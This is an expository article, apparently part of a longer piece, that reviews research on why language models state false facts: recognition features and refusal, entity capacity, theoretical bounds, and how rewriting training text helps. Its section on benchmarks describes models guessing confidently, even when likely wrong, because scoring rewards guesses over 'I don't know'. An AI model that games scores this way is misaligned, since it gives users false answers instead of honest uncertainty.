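A model can decline at the right time only if it has some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises the finding, the model refuses by default, but a familiar name activates features for known entities, which suppress the refusal.

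The Anthropic researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Claude normally declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it did not recognise the name. When they activated the features for known answers, it replied that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing one part of the model changed the answer. The reply also fits the explanation by Lu and colleagues. Once the model no longer declined, it produced an object of roughly the right kind for a person it had learned nothing about.

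Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognises an entity. By changing the activity along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

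The recognition signal also seems to influence whether the model retrieves facts about an entity, as well as whether it declines to answer. Some attention heads normally carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Changing the signal disrupted the attention of these heads.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing mechanism. Pretraining therefore seems to teach a model something about which names it knows, even though its training text seldom describes what a language model knows.

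### Knowing a name without knowing the fact

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact requested about that person. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. On their account, recognising the name suppressed Claude's refusal, and it then guessed. Claude would have declined to answer if the researcher had been less famous.

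The signal can also operate when what the model has learned is wrong. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, yet changing the recognition features still steered its answers. These features therefore seem to track whether an entity is familiar to the model, not whether the model's facts about it are correct.

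This may be why models so rarely declined in the WikiProfile tests. All the subjects had Wikipedia pages, so the models probably recognised most of the names, even when they could not recall the facts. It also suggests that models are most likely to answer wrongly about subjects they half know, because they decline when a name is completely unknown and usually recall the right fact when it is very familiar.

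SyntHal's subjects should be unfamiliar to the models and so trigger the default refusal, yet all four models answered some questions about them, and Qwen2.5 answered most. The refusal may be weak in small models, the instruction to reply in a short phrase may override it, or a linear relation may supply an answer so readily that the answer overrides it. Researchers could test the last explanation by weakening the refusal by the same amount for several relations. If it is right, models should begin to answer questions about constellations before questions about chief executives.

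### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposed the explanation that the Fields Institute summarised, that models guess because training and evaluation reward it. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank. Most tests of language models use the same scoring, and developers want their models to do well on them.

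Suppose that a model is 30% confident in its best answer to a question. With ordinary scoring, it can expect

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points

if it answers, and 0 if it says "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected score for answering is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points

and the model should decline. The same reasoning gives a penalty for any level of confidence that the examiner wants to require. If *p* is the model's confidence and *t* is the required level, the examiner deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

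*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A required confidence of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives a penalty of nine. For 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper gives two, which does not match its own formula). At that level, the model with 30% confidence would lose an average of 1.8 points by answering.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which declining may still score lower than a decent answer containing a hallucination. The researchers therefore think that more tests for hallucination will not help much, because developers will continue to compete on the main ones. They want the main tests to penalise errors and to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering.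 India's entrance exam for engineering colleges penalises wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

Stating the required confidence matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A doctor might want answers only above 90% confidence, while someone brainstorming for a quiz might accept 20%. If a test states its penalty for wrong answers, the same model can do well at every level by adjusting how often it declines to answer. Otherwise, it has to guess which level the user needs.

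### What the grading argument leaves open

The argument shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but not that scoring has made real models guess. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different penalties and comparing them, but Kalai and colleagues argue from the scoring rules alone. Later training also does not always encourage guessing. On SyntHal, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave specific answers to about two thirds of the questions, and the chat version to only a fifth. Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining itself produces errors, for statistical reasons unrelated to exams, and that scoring explains why so many of these errors persist.

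OpenAI's post about the paper comes closest to a direct comparison. It gives results for two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of one point for each error, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, so GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors mainly because it declined to answer more often. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so we can't be certain that scoring caused the difference.

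A penalty also helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty, even to a question they usually get right. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer would give it under any of the penalties above. Asking a model to answer only if it knows does not always work either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Any date is a plausible birthday, so a model can always produce an object of the right kind for this relation too.

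### Frontier models in autumn 2026

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the company, which compares AI models, launched in October 2026. It asks difficult questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

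Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Fable must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon's net score and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable thus gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

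Hallucination rates varied just as widely on the previous version of the test. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model in one of Artificial Analysis's 2026 rankings, with 57% correct. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Small models generally store far fewer facts than large ones, so this one probably avoided errors by declining nearly every question it could not answer. If failing to learn relations were enough to cause hallucinations, it should have had one of the highest rates.

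### Scoring that rewards declining

Some of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised has since changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the October 2026 version of its main index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those percentage points and a low hallucination rate for the other 5.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 72 right and answers the other 28 wrongly instead of declining, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If the second part of the score is 100% minus that rate, the model earns 7.2 of the 15 points, all for accuracy. If it declines the 40 questions instead, it earns 11 points, 6 for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucinations. If only accuracy counted, guessing would score higher, by 72 to 60.

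In November, Artificial Analysis also added an option to decline to a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests that had given no credit for "I don't know". The company words that option in ten different ways. This version belongs to a separate index, whose main score depends on both correctness and confidence. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, with wrong answers scoring higher when the model's confidence is lower.

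### Fewer false answers without many more facts

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero on the first version of AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead soon afterwards, had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis was 56%. These figures imply that it answered about 39% of the questions wrongly and hardly ever declined.

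Gemini 4 Carbon gave 34 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but only about 3 points more correct ones. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Carbon probably knows more than this comparison suggests. But greater knowledge would turn wrong answers into correct ones, not refusals, so most of the improvement must have come from declining to answer more often. The figures are not enough to identify which change in training caused this. Carbon still failed to answer about 41% of the questions correctly, but it gave false answers to only 5%.

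## Would errors remain if every relation were explicit?

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) reports on models that Google DeepMind trained only on fact triples, in which every relation has an explicit label. The best model still gave false answers to about 5% of questions about facts in its own training data.

### Training on labelled triples

The researchers took the triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind Google's search engine. They wrote each triple as a short string, with separate markers before the subject, relation and object. They trained transformers with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch to predict these strings token by token. Training took up to 200 passes through the smallest dataset, which had about 6.5 million triples, but only one or two through the largest, which had nearly 560 million.

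To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and let it fill in the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the graph did not list it for that subject and relation. The training data contained the right answers word for word and no wrong ones, so false training data cannot explain the errors.

The 5% figure is for the largest model after its longest training on the smallest set. The rate fell to about 1.5% when Hron and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. They point out, however, that an easy way to hallucinate less is to make fewer claims. Many subjects have several correct objects for the same relation, such as the tracks on an album, and the model named fewer of them at zero temperature.

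The models did much worse on subjects left out of training. Every model gave false answers to at least half of the questions about them. A model cannot work out the track names of an unfamiliar album from other triples, so it has to guess.

### Why more facts meant more errors

Language models usually get better at predicting text when they train on more of it, but here adding triples made a model of a given size worse, even with the same number of passes through the data. Hron and colleagues say this is because most of the facts had to be memorised, since nothing else in the data implied them, and because each triple appeared only once per pass. Ordinary text repeats popular facts in different words and reuses the same grammar and stock phrases, so training on a new page also helps a model predict other pages, whereas a new triple mostly adds one more fact to memorise.

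The models needed at least 20 passes over their training text to get close to their lowest error rate, while developers at the time usually made one or a few. The best models were also about ten times larger than the standard guideline recommended for that amount of data. Long training eventually made them worse at guessing facts about new subjects.

The researchers also finetuned copies of each model to judge whether its answers were right. Larger, longer-trained models made fewer errors, but the copies had more trouble detecting them. Teaching such a model to decline questions it would get wrong could therefore be difficult.

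This experiment refutes only the strongest claim for explicit relations, that they would be enough to prevent hallucinations. Hron and colleagues did not train matching models on the same facts in prose, so we cannot tell whether making the relations explicit helped. They also removed the repetition that a rewritten version of ordinary text would keep. The models had seen no examples of "I don't know", and all of them were small by current standards. The researchers report how often the models were wrong but not which wrong objects they named, so familiar associations may still have caused some errors.

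### How many facts fit in a model

A model may also forget facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. In a 2024 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people with random attributes. Because the attributes were random, the researchers could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A choice among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice between two takes one bit.

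| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

Each person therefore takes about 48 bits. The biographies also give the city where a person works, but this adds almost nothing because it follows from the employer. A model that learns which city goes with each employer does not have to store the city separately for each person, so learning how facts are related saves space.

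Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and designs could store about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters can hold about 200 million bits. Recording which names exist adds about 5 bits per person, bringing the total to 53, so the model has room for roughly 3.8 million people. It reaches this limit only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, though the wording can vary. With 100 appearances, the limit drops to 1 bit per parameter.

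By the same rule, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but this comparison depends on a rough guess about how much information those texts contain.

The rule helps to explain the results from Google's triples. The largest model could hold at most about 3.2 billion bits. Suppose, for illustration, that each triple takes 50 bits. The smallest training set would then contain about 330 million bits, which fit easily, and the largest about 28 billion, which cannot fit however long the model trains. Lack of space therefore probably does not explain the 5% error rate on the smallest set. Much of that error came from choosing tokens at random, since the rate fell to 1.5% when the model always chose the most probable token.

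Ordinary training text also contains much that is useless for answering questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, the models' capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times in training, but by only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The marker helped the models store far more facts without making any relation more explicit.

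### Size and obscure facts in 2026

Small models can now reason as well as much larger models once did. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to test whether small models can also recall more facts than before. The questions cover facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year an institution was founded. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

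Newer models were hardly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as quickly as other skills. However, the test counts refusals as wrong answers, so newer models' scores may understate their factual knowledge if they decline to answer more often.

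Li also cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all of Wikidata. Limited capacity may therefore be a serious obstacle to storing obscure facts, which is one argument for keeping them in an outside database. It is a less plausible explanation for errors about prominent facts, since GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile.

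### Facts that appear only once

Even a model with unlimited space cannot store a fact that its training text leaves out. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how many false statements this should cause. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot infer from other facts.

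Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, all of them true. Eight hundred concern 100 famous people, with eight statements each. The other 200 each concern a different person, whose birthday appears nowhere else. How likely is it that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern somebody new? The Good–Turing estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once:

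200 / 1,000 = 20%

The reasoning is that if a source keeps mentioning people only once, it probably has many more people whom it has not mentioned yet.

A model that predicts this source well should therefore give about 20% of its probability to the birthdays of people missing from its training data. That data doesn't show which of the 365 dates is right for any of them. If the model spreads that 20% evenly over the dates, 364/365 of it goes to false statements. About 19.9% of the birthday statements it generates will then be false, even though its training data contains no false ones.

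In the example, the model can memorise all 200 of the birthdays that appear once. Its false statements are about other people, and the 200 birthdays are used only to estimate how common those people are, so the result does not mean that models get facts wrong if they have seen them only once. Kalai and Vempala show that a model that memorises every training fact and guesses about the rest can come close to the result's minimum error rate, so the minimum could not be much higher in general.

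Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear several times in its training text or that follow rules, such as those of arithmetic. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does not explain why ChatGPT invented an article to support a medical claim. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model's limited capacity may cause such errors.

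### What calibration adds

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole pieces of information, because many different sentences can state the same fact. With a probability of at least 99%, their bound for regular facts is

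hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible false statements) − 7/√*n*

where *M* is the Good–Turing estimate and *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches, the third term is tiny, because the number of possible false statements about who ate what, where and when is enormous. But each birthday has only 364 false alternatives. The third term is then 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing when *M* is 0.2.

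Kalai and colleagues, whose work on tests that reward guessing came a year later, proved a much tighter version. It also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" in the training data:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *K* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures miscalibration. With *M* = 0.2, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the rate is at least

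0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

They also describe a calibrated model whose rate in this case would be at most about 20.1%. So under these assumptions, the lowest possible rate is between 18% and 20.1%.

### From judging statements to writing them

The same paper gives a more general explanation, which also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number in each. In the judging test, half the statements come from real text, which they assume is always true, and half are random picks from *E*. To use a language model as a judge, accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and reject the rest. Then

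rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The judge accepts a statement only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice that share. So each false statement that the judge accepts adds more than twice as much to the model's writing error rate as to its judging error rate.

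The judge may also reject true statements. If these make up a share *r* of real text, they make up *r*/2 of the test, because only half of the test comes from real text. The total probability that a calibrated model gives to all rejected statements, true or false, is within *δ* of *r*. The true ones get at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to false statements, which get at least *r* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*. This is again twice the judging error, minus the two corrections. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

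The bound can be close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model knows none of 100 people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 36,500 possible statements about them. Each statement's probability is slightly below the judge's threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all, including the true ones that make up half the test. With *δ* equal to zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 100/36,400, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

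Training that works well should keep the gap *δ* small, because pretraining minimises average prediction error. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling all those probabilities down together would lower that error.

### A place for the learning claim

The inequality does not depend on how a model works internally, so it would hold even for a model that had learned every relation in its training text, as long as the model was calibrated and some facts were missing from that text.

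Kalai and colleagues also consider models that cannot represent a relation at all. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two words before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" need the endings "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to make the same prediction for each. If the prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More examples would not help, because the model cannot connect the pronoun at the start of the sentence with the one at the end.

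The learning claim describes this kind of failure, and the theorem confirms that it leads to errors. But the missing birthdays also lead to errors, even though the model has learned everything in its training text. The learning claim can therefore explain some hallucinations but not all of them.

### What later training can change

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, although some journalists and researchers have concluded from theoretical results that they are. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program escapes the bound because it is not calibrated to ordinary text, in which people seldom answer a question with "I don't know".

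The bounds apply to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to decline more often than its training text would suggest, but this makes it less well calibrated. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the version trained further with reinforcement learning was less so. We therefore cannot infer from the bounds how often a finished chatbot hallucinates, because that also depends on whether its developers reward it for guessing.

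Few real facts are as arbitrary as the theorems require. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, which is a clue to their birthplace. A model that has learned these relations can guess right more often than one that picks at random, even about people who don't appear in its training text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that follow a mild pattern. They add that real text, which puts many facts in one document, might allow a lower hallucination rate than their theorem does.

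### Can enough data make hallucinations negligible?

A separate argument that errors are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. A 2024 proof showed that for some possible set of right answers, every computable language model answers infinitely many questions wrongly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but argue that it matters little in practice, because users can still be extremely unlikely to ask any of those questions. Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but only about one in a million of the questions users ask will be among them.

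Suzuki and colleagues then prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as low as we like. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in its training data with the answer and returns an empty string for any other question. It works once the data contain nearly every question anybody will ask. The amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, though most are gibberish. They describe the program as a tool for the proof and do not recommend it for practical use.

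This result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. As the training data grow to include every likely question many times over, the share of facts that appear only once shrinks towards zero, and so does the minimum rate of hallucination. No collection of text comes close to that point for new and obscure facts. Suzuki and colleagues leave Kalai and Vempala's work out of scope on the ground that it concerns training data that differ from the real world. That is not quite right, since Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents and the later text come from the same source.

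### Knowledge and confident errors emerge together

The theorems describe a finished model, not how it learns. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning in a small transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and regularly tested it on wordings it had not seen for the person in question.

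The model learned in three phases. It quickly picked up which cities, universities and employers were common overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of an ideal model with no information about any individual. After that, it learned facts about particular people. With ten times as many people, the plateau lasted about six times as long.

During the plateau, the model's attention gradually shifted towards the person's name at the points where it had to predict an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. So the model learned to attend to the subject of a fact before it learned the facts themselves.

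The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, it correctly gave each possible answer a probability roughly equal to that answer's overall frequency. When it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident false predictions about people it had not seen. Suppose there are 200 equally common birth cities. A model that gives each a probability of 1/200 has an average error of −log(1/200), or 5.3. If it instead gives one wrong city 90% and divides the rest equally among the others, its error rises to 7.6.

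By the definition used here, the model would also have hallucinated during the plateau if it had been made to name a city, because it would usually have named the wrong one. Its unjustified confidence emerged later, when it learned to connect people with their attributes, and that timing still counts against the causal claim. However, the model was less confident about people outside its training data than about people in it, and this difference could help it decline to answer.

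Zucchet and colleagues then finetuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of the information it had stored about the old ones and had learned very little about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that seem to store many of its facts. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped the model recover some of the lost facts but did not prevent it from losing them at first.

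## Does rewriting the training text help?

The models that Hron and colleagues trained on labelled triples still gave false answers, but the study had no comparable models trained on prose, so its results can't show whether the labels helped. Other researchers have compared different ways of writing the same facts. In all of these experiments, the model still stores the facts in its weights, and only the training text changes.

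Most of these studies report only the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If a model always answers, a higher share means fewer false answers. If it can decline, it may give more correct answers and also more false ones, as o4-mini did compared with GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

### Triples or sentences

The first attempts to add knowledge graphs to training used much smaller models than today's. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. K-BERT inserted facts from a graph into training sentences, which turned each sentence into a small tree. ERNIE used a separate network to process entities. ERNIE 3.0, a different system, trained on triples together with sentences that expressed them. Such methods must match triples to text, which is difficult for a graph with millions of entries.

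In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's T5 models, which have 250 million to 11 billion parameters, directly on Wikidata triples. They hid the subject or object of each triple and trained the models to restore it. One exercise was "Pulp Fiction, award received", followed by a blank. They trained other copies of the models to restore missing names in sentences that another program had generated from the same triples, such as one about Quentin Tarantino winning the Palme d'Or for *Pulp Fiction*. In both cases, half of the training text was ordinary web text. A third set of copies trained only on extra web text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model after finetuning on questions.

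| Extra training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| Web text | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
| Web text and triples | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |
| Web text and sentences | 45.9 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

Triples did slightly better than sentences here, though sentences sometimes did better in the smaller models. Both helped most on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, because Wikidata contains the answers to most of those questions.

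This is close to the clean test of the remedy claim, since both versions came from the same Wikidata snapshot and the models trained for the same number of steps. But the generated sentences already state each relation plainly, so the result suggests that a bare triple teaches little more than an explicit sentence does. It doesn't show how either compares with an ordinary article, where a reader may have to work out some of the relations.

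Moiseev and colleagues also trained an 800-million-parameter T5 on a small graph of roughly 135,000 facts about films, for about 380 passes through the data. Its accuracy on questions that needed one fact rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. On questions that needed two or three, it rose by only about one point. The model had memorised many of the facts but still could not chain them together. Balesni and colleagues later found the same failure in models that had learned the two facts in each pair from separate documents.

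### Varied wording and order

If explicit statements are not enough, varying them may matter more. In a 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by comparing repeated passages with varied ones.

As in their later study of how many facts a model can store, they used biographies of invented people. There were 100,000 people, and each biography had six sentences, each giving one detail such as a birth date or an employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions and answers were not.

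| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in its own order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the start of a sentence, they predicted the first token of the missing detail more than 99% of the time. Using a larger model and as many as 1,350 passes through the text did not make it possible to answer questions about the facts. Every sentence in every version states its relation explicitly, so explicitness cannot explain the difference.

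To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In a model trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer almost 100% of the time just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently tied the employer to the details before it, for example by associating a certain birth date and university with working for Meta. In a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six details almost perfectly right after the person's name.

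This is one of the clearest cases of a model learning which words follow which instead of how a person and an employer are related. It also explains why models trained on the fixed biographies had partial success only with birth dates. They answered 33% of those questions correctly, and the birth date was the only detail that always came straight after the name.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text for only some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. Zucchet and colleagues later found a partial explanation. A model learns to attend to names sooner when some people appear often in its training text, and it can then use that ability for everyone else. In their experiments, models stored more facts overall when they trained on a small group of people before the whole population.

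Allen-Zhu and Li also improved recall without rewriting the biographies. When they mixed the questions and answers into pretraining instead of saving them for finetuning, a model trained on only one biography per person answered 86.6% of the new questions correctly. They still recommend rewriting rare but important text before pretraining, and suggest a small model could do it, because rewriting a passage does not require knowing its facts in advance.

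### Text about how things are related

A rewritten biography repeats the same six facts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to draw more out of each document with a method called EntiGraph, which has three steps:

1. Give a document to GPT-4 and ask for a list of its important people, places and concepts.
2. Pick two or three items from the list, give GPT-4 the document again, and ask it to explain how those items are related in it. Repeat with other combinations.
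3. Train a smaller model on the explanations.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The method produced 455 million tokens of new text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text, mixed with some general text to preserve its other abilities. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without giving it the books. Training raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the books, so Llama cannot have learned only what GPT-4 already knew about them. Training on the original books instead slightly lowered Llama's accuracy.

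Yang and colleagues also had the books paraphrased repeatedly, to see what the explanations added. Paraphrases helped less than the same amount of explanatory text, and adding more soon brought smaller gains, so the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*. On general questions that join several facts, EntiGraph scored 26.5 out of 100 and rephrasing scored 22.9. On questions about a company's safety rules, EntiGraph scored 21.5 and rephrasing 9.8. The model had scored 17.4 on the safety questions before training on either text, so rephrasing made it worse, perhaps because the shared training settings did not suit that method.

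Models therefore learn more from text about relations than from paraphrases. But that text is also more varied, and Yang and colleagues themselves attribute much of the gain to variety. Jiang and colleagues compared EntiGraph with a method that turns documents into plain questions and answers. The question-and-answer method scored 26.8 and 28.0 on the two tests, at least as high as EntiGraph on both. If stating relations were the main reason for the gain, EntiGraph should have scored higher.

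### From 3% of the links to 88%

A language model can learn more from rewritten text even when the rewriting adds no information to the source. Yang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of a learner that memorises every link it reads but cannot infer any others.

Suppose that there are 100 entities and that the source states a link for a random 3% of the possible pairs. The learner then knows 3% of the links. EntiGraph repeatedly picks two entities, looks for a chain of stated links from the first to the second, and writes down a direct link from the first to everything along the chain. If the source links A to B and B to C, the new text also links A to C. Given enough new text, the learner knows every pair that a chain connects. In a large network, the share of such pairs is about

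*C* = (1 − *ρ*)²

where *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = *e*^(*λ*(*ρ* − 1)), and *λ* is the average number of links leading out of each entity. In this example *λ* is 3, which makes *ρ* about 0.06 and *C* about 0.88. The learner goes from 3% of the links to roughly 88% without a single fact from outside the source. A more general version of the formula closely fits the way Llama's accuracy rose as the researchers added text.

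However, the links in this model show only that A and C are connected, not how, so the same mathematics would describe a language model that learned only which things occur together. The good fit is evidence that language models benefit when someone else combines facts for them, but it does not show that they learn the relations.

### False claims in summaries

Yang and colleagues are among the few to count false statements directly. They finetuned their models to follow instructions, then asked them to summarize each article given only its title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the article.

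When the researchers asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made many more false claims but added hardly any important true ones. The EntiGraph model added important true claims with only a small increase in false ones, about the same as for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of text, it also made fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases. For this task, rewriting the text both improved recall and reduced hallucination.

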